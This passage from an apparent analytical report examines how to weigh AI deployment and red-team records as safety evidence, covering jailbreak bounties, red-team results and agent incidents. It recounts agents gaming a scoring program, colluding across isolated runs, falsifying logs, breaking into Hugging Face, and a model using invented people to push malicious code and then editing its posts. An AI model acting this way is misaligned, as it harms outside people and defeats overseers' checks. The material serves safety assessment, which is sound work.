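Developers can't repair a neural network line by line, so they usually remove a failure by training the model further, which changes many of its internal numbers at once. This may prevent the failure only on inputs that resemble the known trigger, as happened with KataGo's ring attack, and it may cause new failures. A developer who has trained away 200 failures therefore has less reason for confidence than curl's maintainers had after 200 fixes, and has to search the retrained model again.

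Failures are also much easier to recognise in software. Anthropic used an automatic detector of memory errors to check 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, and all of them were real. No comparable tool can check whether a chatbot's answer would help someone build a weapon, so searchers have to rely on human or AI judges, who make mistakes.

The difference between software and neural networks isn't absolute. The October release of curl included 476 sets of changes, any of which could have introduced a new flaw. Stenberg has also noticed that when the curl project announces fixes, researchers immediately use AI models to look for similar mistakes that the fixes missed. HAWK's weakness wasn't in a single line of code either. Doubling the key size would have restored the scheme's strength, but it would have lost the efficiency that was its main advantage.

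AI developers can still fix some failures in ordinary code, because a deployed model depends on conventional software for its tools and permissions. If a model might delete a company's backups, the developer can train it not to, but then has to search for prompts that get around the training. If the developer instead removes the model's permission to delete backups, and the software enforces this correctly, no prompt can make the model use that permission.

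## How to read a record of jailbreak attempts

People attack public AI models every day. Some want a weapons recipe or a rude poem, and many just enjoy seeing the safeguards fail. The developer therefore has a good objection to the argument so far. A billion conversations with a public model already include deliberate search, so a model that gets through a year of them without a catastrophe has been tested in a way that the residents' locks never were.

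The objection is correct that these attacks are evidence for claim 3, that people who search for a failure will not find one. But there are far fewer than a billion of these attacks.

### From a billion conversations to 300 campaigns

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attempt to break the model, so the record contains 100,000 attempts. If none of them caused a catastrophic failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3×10⁻⁵ per attempt, or about one success in 33,000. That is 10,000 times weaker than the bound per conversation, but it still seems reassuring.

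However, the attempts depend on one another. A searcher who fails changes a few words and tries again. If forty similar messages all fail for the same reason, the developer learns little more from them than from one. It is better to count *search campaigns*, each of which is one searcher's connected series of attempts. If the 100,000 attempts came from 300 campaigns and none succeeded, the upper bound on the success rate is 1% per campaign. At that rate, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the next 100 campaigns succeeds.

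The record can't rule out a 63% risk, but that figure isn't a forecast. An assessor who starts with a uniform prior would put the chance at 25%.

For campaigns of average length, the two bounds agree, because 333 attempts at 3×10⁻⁵ each also come to 1%. They differ for longer campaigns. The bound per attempt implies at most a 26% chance of success for a searcher who makes 10,000 attempts, assuming that later attempts are no more likely to succeed than earlier ones. But a searcher who learns may be far more likely to succeed late in the campaign. If nobody in the record went beyond 2,000 attempts, the record provides no evidence about what happens after that.

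Many of the 300 campaigns will also deserve little weight. Trying to make the model swear doesn't test whether it would help with a nerve agent, and pasting in a prompt from a forum and giving up after ten minutes mostly repeats a test others already ran. If only 20 campaigns were serious attempts to get catastrophic help, the bound rises to 14% per campaign. Five new serious campaigns could then have a better than even chance of at least one success.

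Successful attackers also have a good reason to keep quiet. Someone who spent a month trying to get a nerve agent recipe won't report getting it, though a student who got one by accident might. If the developer notices only half of the successes, the bound for the 20 serious campaigns rises again, to 28%. The developer may also undercount the attacks, because a prompt that gets past the safeguards may well evade the program that searches the logs for attacks.

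### Thousands of paid hours

Developers can avoid some of this guesswork by paying people to attack a model under known conditions. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe an early test of this kind at Anthropic. They built a prototype of the classifiers the company now uses to screen conversations, and invited 405 people, including experienced red-teamers, to get past it. The task was to make the guarded model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A universal jailbreak could earn up to $15,000.

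The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They extracted some harmful information, but nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

Even if all 405 people took part and each ran one independent campaign, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.7% per campaign. At that rate, a hundred new campaigns would have a 52% chance of at least one success. Using the low estimate of 3,242 hours, the test can't rule out one universal jailbreak per 1,100 hours, which is a month's work for a team of seven.

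One reported attempt did appear to succeed. An error in the surrounding software had let participants see up to 128 more tokens, or roughly 100 words, after the classifier flagged an answer as harmful. Sharma and colleagues blamed the error and didn't count the report against the classifiers. That is fair in a test of classifiers, but a record of the whole system should count it, because an attacker doesn't care which part failed.

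In February 2025 Anthropic opened a later version to the public, and somebody found a universal jailbreak within days. The first test was a poor guide partly because the system had changed. The prototype had refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic made later versions more lenient.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs using eight questions. It classifies an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the questions, and as universal if it gets such answers to all eight.

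| Design | Queries from paid testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap classifier, then a better one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Testers reported that the four universal jailbreaks against the first design took an average of 27 hours to find. The one against the second design took 100 hours. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk vulnerability.

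The designs probably did get better, but the counts are too small to prove it. If the final version were as weak as the first, a test of 198,000 queries would still find no more than one high-risk vulnerability about 12% of the time, and no universal jailbreak 32% of the time. Both calculations treat the queries as independent, but the queries came from a limited number of testers, so luck could explain even more of the difference. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments between some tests.

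The third design shows how much a clean result depends on who was searching. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for it, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Ten minutes or seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has employed such experts for several years. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, these experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. With these jailbreaks, the models gave forbidden answers almost as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

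This largely answers the objection that a public model's record already includes search. The institute's red team has worked with OpenAI on GPT-5 and with Anthropic on its classifiers, and millions of people have used those companies' models without any known attack with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Skilled searchers did find jailbreaks, so this clean record can't mean that they would have failed. More likely, few people with the necessary skill wanted such a weapon, and the developers fixed many of the weaknesses that testers reported.

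The institute always succeeds, so it reports how long each jailbreak took. In its best-known comparison, of two systems released six months apart, testers needed ten minutes to get the first to help with biological misuse and more than seven hours for the second.

These are single measurements, so luck could matter. If both systems were equally hard to break and a tester was equally likely to succeed in any minute of work, the second would take at least 40 times as long as the first only about 2% of the time. So the improvement is probably real, but the true ratio could be much smaller or larger than 40.

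The ten minutes also depended on other people's earlier work, because the testers broke the first system with an attack that was already public. They had to invent a new one for the second. As with the ring attack on KataGo, finding a method can take far more effort than using it. Once someone publishes an attack that took seven hours to develop, everybody else can use it in ten minutes until the developer fixes the weakness.

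*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that recent models from different companies took between 30 minutes and five hours to jailbreak. Davies, who leads the institute's red team, calls time "a pretty rough metric". One model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A developer who reports a five-hour time for biological misuse therefore hasn't shown much about how well the model resists requests for help with fraud or hacking.

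Smarter models weren't much harder to break. When the institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance in a public attack competition, the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies thinks most of the progress came from companies that invested in specific safeguards. He also says his team developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders improved, and he expects determined adversaries to do the same.

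More recent results fit that expectation. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the red team had got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips in about six hours.

### Two models that broke and two that held

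FAR.AI measures in dollars how hard a model is to jailbreak. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same 1,500 attacks on flagship models from four companies in the summer of 2026. They built the attacks from 67 components, mostly adapted from public sources. A program combined the components at random for 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for the other 500. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three-quarters of the test requests in one field, such as explosives or hacking.

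| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The expert's choices worked about 12 times as often as random ones on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini. These ratios directly measure how much one person's experience adds to a search, even when that person doesn't adapt to the model's answers.

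The $14,000 figure for the last two models is a calculated lower bound on the *average* cost of breaking them, not an amount anyone paid. With no successes in 1,500 attacks, Timm and colleagues can use a version of the rule of three to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 500 attacks of this kind would work. They then calculated what a search would cost if working attacks were as common as the data allow. If the average were exactly $14,000, one attacker in ten would still succeed for less than $1,500.

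The two models "held" in the sense that none of these 1,500 fixed attacks was a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues left out all methods that adapt an attack to the model's answers, because running them for every case would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these methods can work especially well on the most robust models. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says the result is "not a certificate of safety".

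Adaptive attacks have got harmful answers from Claude Fable 5. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* reports 477 successes for one such method, 247 at its first step. This doesn't contradict FAR.AI's result, since succeeding on one request is much easier than finding a jailbreak that works on most requests in a field. But someone who reads only that the model "held" could easily assume that it refused everything.

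The result also depends on the set-up. FAR.AI tested the models in plain conversation, without tools. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) warns that a model's resistance to the same attacks can change when standing instructions give it a different personality. A company that builds its own assistant on Claude or GPT therefore can't assume that the leaderboard's result applies to that assistant.

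No attack counted as universal against any of the four models in biology, but this could partly reflect errors by the AI grader that judged the answers. When FAR.AI's staff checked a sample by hand, they found that the grader had missed 24% of the real jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology. If an attack worked on every biology request and the grader missed a third of its successes, the attack would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal.

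This matters less for the two strongest companies. The staff also read 100 responses from each of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, earlier models by the same developers, and after a second look found no jailbreaks. By the rule of three, up to about 3% of such responses could still be jailbreaks, but the rate would be much higher if a reliable jailbreak were common among the attacks.

The exact dollar amounts deserve little trust. FAR.AI's announcement gives $24 as the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 for hacking, apparently by dividing the money spent by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also calculate a stricter figure of $206, which discounts near-duplicate jailbreaks and includes the cost of confirming that one works reliably. That figure rises to $954 for an attacker who skips the quick first check and tests every candidate in full. All these figures assume that the attacker already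 has FAR.AI's tools.

The ranking is much more reliable. It stayed the same however Timm and colleagues set up the calculation, and the gap is more than a hundredfold, so even large errors would probably not change the order. This is good evidence that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist this family of attacks far better than the other two models do.

### Why cost is a better measure than success rate

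Most tests of safeguards report a success rate, the share of attempts or requests that got a harmful answer. A tester can lower that rate without making the model safer. If ten of 1,000 attempts succeed, the rate is 1%. If the tester adds 9,000 hopeless attempts, the rate drops to 0.1%, although the same ten attempts still work.

A success rate also doesn't measure how much effort the attack took. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, imagine a user asking two models for a defamatory article. One writes it immediately, while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. If the test allows ten tries, the success rate is 100% for both. Cryptographers have long avoided this problem by asking how much computation it takes to break a system, which they call its *work factor*, and the paper applies this idea to language models.

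One study tested three kinds of attack on ten small open models and measured the computation each attack needed to succeed on half the requests. The attack that needed the least computation succeeded within ten tries on 99% of requests to the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 94% of requests to a model 14 times larger. Breaking the larger model took nearly three times as much computation, a difference that the similar success rates don't show.

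The amount of computation a jailbreak takes can also mislead if the tester hasn't tried the most efficient attack. On the larger model, the least efficient of the three attacks needed about 18 times as much computation as the most efficient. A developer who tried only the least efficient one would greatly overestimate the model's resistance, since a real attacker would use the most efficient one available. Safety training can also increase the computation one attack needs while reducing what another needs, as happened with a version of Qwen3.

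A defence that blocks attacks nobody adapted to it may still fail against attacks designed to counter it. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite work by Nasr and others, who tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attacks designed to counter each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time.

The simplest cost measure, from *TRACE* (2026), is the average amount spent on a request divided by the success rate. If attackers spend $3 per request and succeed on 5% of them, each success costs $60. *TRACE* then compares this with the cost for the same model without the defence. If that is $1.50, the defence has made a success 40 times as expensive. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) instead adjusts the success rate by giving less weight to successes that took many steps. The resulting score is convenient for ranking attacks, but it doesn't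 measure what an attacker would have to spend, because the size of the penalty is a matter of choice.

For a catastrophe, the most relevant figure is usually the cost of finding the *first* universal jailbreak, because an attacker needs only one and can then reuse it or give it away. The average cost per success can be much lower because it spreads the cost of the search over every success that follows. If an attacker spends $10,000 finding a jailbreak and then uses it 1,000 times at almost no cost, the average is about $10 per success, but the attacker still needed $10,000 to get the first one.

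Whether the cost is high enough to deter an attack depends on the attacker. $14,000 would put off most people who jailbreak chatbots for fun. It probably wouldn't stop an organised group planning to kill thousands, and it's well below the $100,000 or so that Anthropic spent finding the weakness in HAWK.

### When searching gets cheaper

AI agents make jailbreaks easier to find because they can do work that used to take an expert's time. An agent can write an attempt, read the answer and try something else thousands of times in a row, and its owner can run many copies at once. The Star reports that the UK institute's team sent one chatbot thousands of automated questions until it gave step-by-step instructions for a lethal mixture.

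Agents can also use less computation than older automated methods. *Risk Under Pressure* includes one attack that uses a language model to revise each failed attempt and another that adjusts the text mathematically, with full access to the target's internal numbers. Both attacks succeeded on at least half the requests for seven of the models. For six of these, the language model attack needed between four and ten times less computation, without access to the internal numbers.

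A record of failed campaigns is less reassuring when searching becomes cheaper. Suppose a serious campaign costs $3,000 in expert time, and attackers together spend $300,000 a year. That pays for 100 campaigns, and if each one's chance of success is at the 1% bound, the attackers have a 63% chance of at least one success. If agents cut the cost to $300, the same money pays for 1,000 campaigns, and at least one success becomes almost certain, even though the model is no weaker and the bound per campaign hasn't changed.

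In practice, the risk would probably grow more slowly than this. A thousand copies of one agent tend to try the same attacks and miss the same weaknesses, so they don't amount to a thousand independent campaigns. They may all fail where a different searcher would succeed, just as a fuzzer can stop finding new bugs when a different fuzzer would still find some.

Developers can use the same agents to attack their own models before release. Unlike outsiders, they can see every safeguard's verdict as they search, and they can change the system when they find a weakness. But this takes continued effort with each new model. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) found that a jailbreak published for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

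## How to judge the record when the model itself can search

An AI agent can find a dangerous route without an attacker to guide it. Agents may work on a single task for hours or days, trying something, looking at the result and trying again. Few of the billion conversations in the deployment record include a search like that, so the lack of incidents is weak evidence about what such a search would find.

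A model that searches may only be trying to finish a task or get a high score, or it may have a hidden aim and misbehave only when it judges that doing so would advance that aim. An assessor has to count different things in the record for these two cases.

### Whatever route works

OpenAI's technical report on an incident in July 2026 describes an agent in training that had to publish a post on a mock social media site. The post had to show an exact last-updated time, but the site gave the agent no way to set one. The agent explored the machine it was running on, found that it could take complete control, and used that control to change the time. The training program rewarded it for finishing the task, which can make a model more likely to do similar things again.

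Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to break into an invented company's systems. The model couldn't reach them, but it found a real website with the same name and broke into that. According to its instructions, it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because someone had set up the test wrongly.

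In both cases, the intended route was blocked and another happened to be open. Neither requires a hostile aim. The rule of three still works for failures like this if the assessor counts only situations where the intended route is blocked. Suppose the billion conversations include 10,000 long agent runs in which that happened, and none ended in a catastrophe. The upper bound is 3 in 10,000 per run. If customers start a million such runs next year, the record is consistent with an average of up to 300 catastrophes, even though the bound per conversation is still 3×10⁻⁹.

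### A model that waits

A model with a hidden aim is like a night porter who has keys to most of the building. Suppose he would steal from a flat only when its owner is abroad and the cameras are off. If those two things have never happened on the same night, his record after ten years will be the same as an honest porter's.

A *real opportunity* is a situation in which the model could do serious harm, an unsafe model would expect to gain by it, and somebody would find out afterwards. Suppose an assessor starts with a 1% belief that the model is unsafe, meaning that it would misbehave given the chance. An unsafe model takes each real opportunity 1% of the time, independently of the others, and a safe model never does. If k real opportunities pass without misconduct, the chance that the model is unsafe becomes

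0.01 × 0.99ᵏ / (0.01 × 0.99ᵏ + 0.99)

| Real opportunities | Chance that an unsafe model takes none of them | Remaining chance that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.37% |
| 300 | 5% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.00004% |

The last figure is about 4 in 10 million. The formula doesn't include the number of conversations, so a billion conversations about recipes and cover letters leave the assessor's estimate at 1%, because an unsafe model would have nothing to gain by misbehaving in any of them. A thousand sessions that each offered a real opportunity to gain by misbehaving would be far better evidence, even though a busy chatbot handles that many conversations in less than a second.

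The result depends heavily on how often an unsafe model would act, which nobody knows. If it acted on only one opportunity in 10,000, it would pass up all 1,000 about 90% of the time, and the assessor would still put the chance that the model is unsafe at 0.9%. The record reveals even less about a model that waits for a better opportunity. If one unsafe model in ten would let all 1,000 pass for that reason, the chance of having such a model was 0.1% at the start and is still 0.1% afterwards, over 2,000 times the figure in the last row.

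Opportunities also count for less when they are alike. If the model always makes the same decision in the same situation, 1,000 identical opportunities count as one, and the 1% falls only to 0.99%. The record may also miss unsafe acts, because an unsafe model would be more likely to act when nobody is watching. If somebody would notice only one such act in ten, 1,000 opportunities count as about 100.

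A developer can't list every real opportunity without knowing what an unsafe model would want, but it can count the opportunities for a specific kind of failure. If the concern is that the model will copy itself to an outside computer, the developer can count the sessions in which the model could reach its own weights, had a way to send them out and had no obvious supervision. For a public chatbot, the count may well be zero. A count of zero is a good reason to expect no such theft next year if the model's access stays the same, but it is not evidence that widening that access would be safe.

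### Staged opportunities

Testers can create opportunities much faster than they arise naturally. They can put a model on a fake company network, leave a password where the model can find it, and see what it does, thousands of times. If the model can't tell these tests from real situations, each counts as much as a real opportunity.

A clean test record is weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise tests, because an unsafe model then has every reason to behave as well as a safe one. Suppose an unsafe model would recognise 90% of the tests and misbehave in 1% of the rest. Then 1,000 clean tests provide about as much evidence as 100 real opportunities, and the chance that the model is unsafe falls from 1% to 0.37%. If it would recognise 99% of the tests, they provide about as much evidence as ten real opportunities, and the chance falls only to 0.9%.

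Running more tests makes up for a model's ability to recognize them only if the tests differ in the clues that reveal them. If every fake network has the same implausible file dates, a model that notices them once will probably notice them every time, and more of these tests would add almost nothing. Testers can read the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test, but this finds only the cases where the model wrote down its suspicion.

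Bad behaviour in a test is also ambiguous, because a model that treats the people in it as fictional might do things it would never do to real people. Both large incidents of July 2026 happened during tests, and in both the agents affected real organisations.

### 1,200 agents and a scoring program

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent has to attack a program through one specific flaw. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated through a message board they had improvised inside a shared software service. They sent over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging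 Face.

The agents were trying to pass their tasks, and within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also read their logs and reject answers they had got by cheating, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI wasn't using the log check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

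METR had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at the busiest time. It found an interest in the scoring program in 97 of them and a wish to help the other agents in 21. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. This fits better with a model that takes whatever route works than with one that has waited for a chance to do harm, although METR didn't investigate whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

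About 95% of the activity came from an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so that model had no public record of earlier use. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of agents going on the offensive without permission, so no record of ordinary use contained anything like it.

OpenAI's internal records contained near misses over two months in which a count of disasters would have stayed at zero. In May an agent in training couldn't open a file it needed, so it left a note in a shared service asking others to upload it. More agents soon began leaving notes. By the end of May agents had used the service to reach the internet, and in late June they took control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't have to stop.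 On 4 July the agents' activity broke the service. OpenAI investigated, fixed the problems it found and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day the agents had a new message board.

Several conditions were unlike ordinary use:

- The task was to attack software, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work.
- Many tasks were probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898.
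- Tens of thousands of agents ran at the same time, some of them for days.
- The agents lacked the standing instructions and the automatic reviewer that OpenAI provides in its coding product.

The 198 unsolved tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to take part. Even a very large record of short, solvable tasks would therefore have been a poor guide to this behavior.

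The number of agents also changed the search. Agents working separately each start from nothing, but a discovery posted on the board was soon available to hundreds. Some agents even gave up their own chance of passing to run an experiment that would help the rest. In the twelve-condition example, a searcher gets much further by keeping each condition it has found, and the board let the agents do this together. The 1,200 runs were therefore closer to one very long search than to 1,200 short ones, and an assessor couldn't have predicted the result by multiplying a single agent's failure rate.

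In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 logs that METR examined, the agents also made the log misrepresent what had happened. All the examples METR found were small, obvious trials, and the agents seemed to be trying to fool the scoring program rather than people. Even so, anyone who relies on logs to show that nothing went wrong has to ask whether the model could have altered them. OpenAI also didn't detect suspicious activity until 19 July, eight days after the break-in began and three days after Hugging Face made it public.

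METR couldn't rerun the events because OpenAI had cut off access to the main model, even for its own researchers. METR's three investigators had six days on site and too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to do much of the analysis. They noticed no lies in its work but weren't confident they would have caught any.

OpenAI built a new test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the software and standing instructions that customers get. The automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tried it on. These results are preliminary, but they are good evidence that the same model is much less dangerous in OpenAI's products. Even after a hundredfold reduction, though, the number of attacks would grow with use.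 If the model attempted such an attack in one run in 100 under test conditions and one in 10,000 in a product, a million difficult runs in the product would include about 100 attempts.

The same report gives a reason to distrust records from earlier versions. OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had both become more common as training went on. Agents had sometimes got higher scores this way. An assessor who had watched only the early stages would have thought too well of the finished model.

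### Nine runs out of 43

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident in the same month. It asked agents to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network, which is a standard kind of exercise. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the team ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs an agent took action against real people or organisations. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.

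In the most serious case, Mythos 5 offered malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm, though it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

AISI had routinely allowed internet access in its cyber tests and had never before seen a model try to manipulate real people. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and it admits that it was too slow to revisit that judgment. Another reassuring result came from *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which had tested four models that spring and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging research. That result may be correct, but it concerned a different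 kind of misconduct.

As in OpenAI's tests, the filters against cyberattacks were off and the task was hard. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. That mistake doesn't explain all of this behavior, because the model also went beyond its task in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, because AISI hadn't thought that models with safety training needed to be told.

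Nine out of 43 is about one in five. If the runs were independent, the true rate would probably be between 11% and 35%. But they weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages and working accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the 17 actions by Mythos 5 also belonged to a single line of activity by one agent. The figure is therefore rough, but even a rate several times lower would be far above any we would expect from a billion ordinary conversations.

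The evidence is mixed on whether the model thought any of this was real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent concluded that the website it was using was probably genuine, but the agent still treated the developers there as part of the exercise.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 again often decided that its targets were simulated and gave unsound reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) reports that telling it the target was a real person with no part in the test did not make it attack less often. Other developers' models behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

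These replays weaken the excuse that the model was only playing along. If Mythos 5 had attacked because it sincerely believed that nobody was real, correcting that belief should have reduced the attacks. A model that convinces itself that real people are simulated could also do so while working for a customer. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such conduct as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

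Good behaviour in a replay is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether to credit better training or the models' awareness of being evaluated. Attack rates alone can't show which explanation is right. Suppose an old model attacks in 20% of tests and a new one in 2%. The new model may be ten times safer, or it may recognise 90% of the tests, behave well in those, and attack in 20% of the rest, as the old one did.

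Newer models don't always do better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that this OpenAI model attacked more often than its predecessors GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI ran these tests before the model's release, with another AI model simulating everything the agent did and saw. A customer could not have learned this from a year of using GPT-5.5 without trouble.

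### Were these only tests?

Developers can reasonably reply that both incidents happened in tests of what models can do at their most dangerous, with the usual protections deliberately removed, and that nobody can buy a model in that form. AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. According to Axios, Anthropic wrote in its report on the three cases it disclosed in July that its normal safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. OpenAI's experiments also support this reply.

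A much larger search also supports the reply. After finding a fourth case, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts from its red-team work, evaluations, training and other sources. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. All four came from cybersecurity tests that one outside partner had built. Finding all four is only a small check on the scan, since a scan that missed half of all cases would still find all four about 6% of the time. But if such behaviour were common in Anthropic's other work, the scan would very probably have found more of it.

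The incidents are therefore weak evidence about everyday chat, such as asking for help with a cover letter, where users have no reason to expect the chatbot to break into a company.

The rates look very different, though, depending on which runs an assessor includes:

| Runs included | Number of runs | Runs with an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts in Anthropic's wide scan | 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |
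| Anthropic's first scan, of cyber tests where internet access seemed possible | 141,000 | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's exercise | 43 | 9 | 1 in 5 |

The rows cover different models and acts of differing seriousness, so the table can't be used to rank anything by safety. But it shows how a large number of irrelevant runs can make a behaviour look extremely rare. An assessor who had only the first row would have badly misjudged what Mythos 5 would do in AISI's exercise.

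So the reply is right about ordinary use, but it also means that the earlier record didn't cover these conditions. People who work under similar conditions can't rely on that record. They include the developers themselves, because OpenAI says its research often runs without the safeguards in its products. Some of the conditions are also spreading to ordinary customers, who increasingly give agents internet access, long tasks and other agents to work with. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies.

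The reply that the filters would have stopped the attack also changes the claim to one about the safety of the whole system, and it leaves open whether the model would have tried. That may be enough for a customer, but the argument needs evidence about the filters, including how often they are on. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, they were off for eleven months before the company closed the gap.

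To find out how a model behaves under such conditions, testers have to recreate them on a network that the model can't leave. This doesn't have to take many runs. If Mythos 5 had misbehaved at the rate that AISI observed, ten independent runs would have had about a 90% chance of showing the misbehavior at least once.

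## How much weight to give the record in a safety argument

An assessor usually has some test results like these and some months of public use, and must decide how much weight to give each. Anthropic has assessed roughly the same risk, *sabotage*, several times since October 2025, so we can see how much weight the company and its reviewers gave to deployment and how that judgment held up. Anthropic defines sabotage as autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might secretly do poor work on safety research, or hide a backdoor in code for a future model to use.

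### A report that left the record out

Anthropic (2025) first assessed this risk for Claude Opus 4 and concluded that it was very low but not completely negligible. The model had been public for months, but the company left out most of what it had learned since the release because it wanted an argument it could reuse for later models with similar capabilities, and a new model has no deployment record at release. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise as practice for reports that the company might later have to write.

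The argument did carry over to Claude Opus 4.1, which met the report's conditions. It didn't carry over to Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

Much of the argument was that Opus 4 was clumsy. It often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes, and it couldn't reliably cover its tracks. Anthropic reasoned that if such a model attempted sabotage, it would make visible mistakes often enough for staff to notice.

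A clean record is better evidence about a clumsy model than about a skilled one. Suppose an assessor gives a 5% chance that a model is attempting sabotage, and assumes that such a model would have made ten attempts by now. If staff would notice 30% of a clumsy model's attempts, there is a 97% chance that they would have noticed at least one. If they noticed none, the assessor can lower the 5% to about 0.15%. If staff would notice only 1% of a skilled model's attempts, the same clean record lowers the 5% to about 4.5%. As models become more skilled, a clean record becomes weaker evidence that they aren't attempting sabotage, even if nothing else changes.

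In its report on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, Anthropic gave deployment a larger part, but relied on the lack of warning signs in earlier models. It set three conditions for using an older model's record in this way:

- The older model's training was similar.
- The older model is not dramatically less capable.
- People looked hard for warning signs in the older model and found no significant ones.

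Anthropic added that it couldn't use this argument to declare all its future models safe in advance. Even a model with the same training methods and capabilities could turn out differently if somebody tampered with its training data.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) disputes whether Opus 4.6 met the conditions. Anthropic had privately told METR what had changed in training, and METR had measured the new model's abilities itself. METR thought the changes might be large enough that Opus 4.5's good behaviour gave no strong assurance about Opus 4.6.

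### What a few weeks of public use could reveal

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations".

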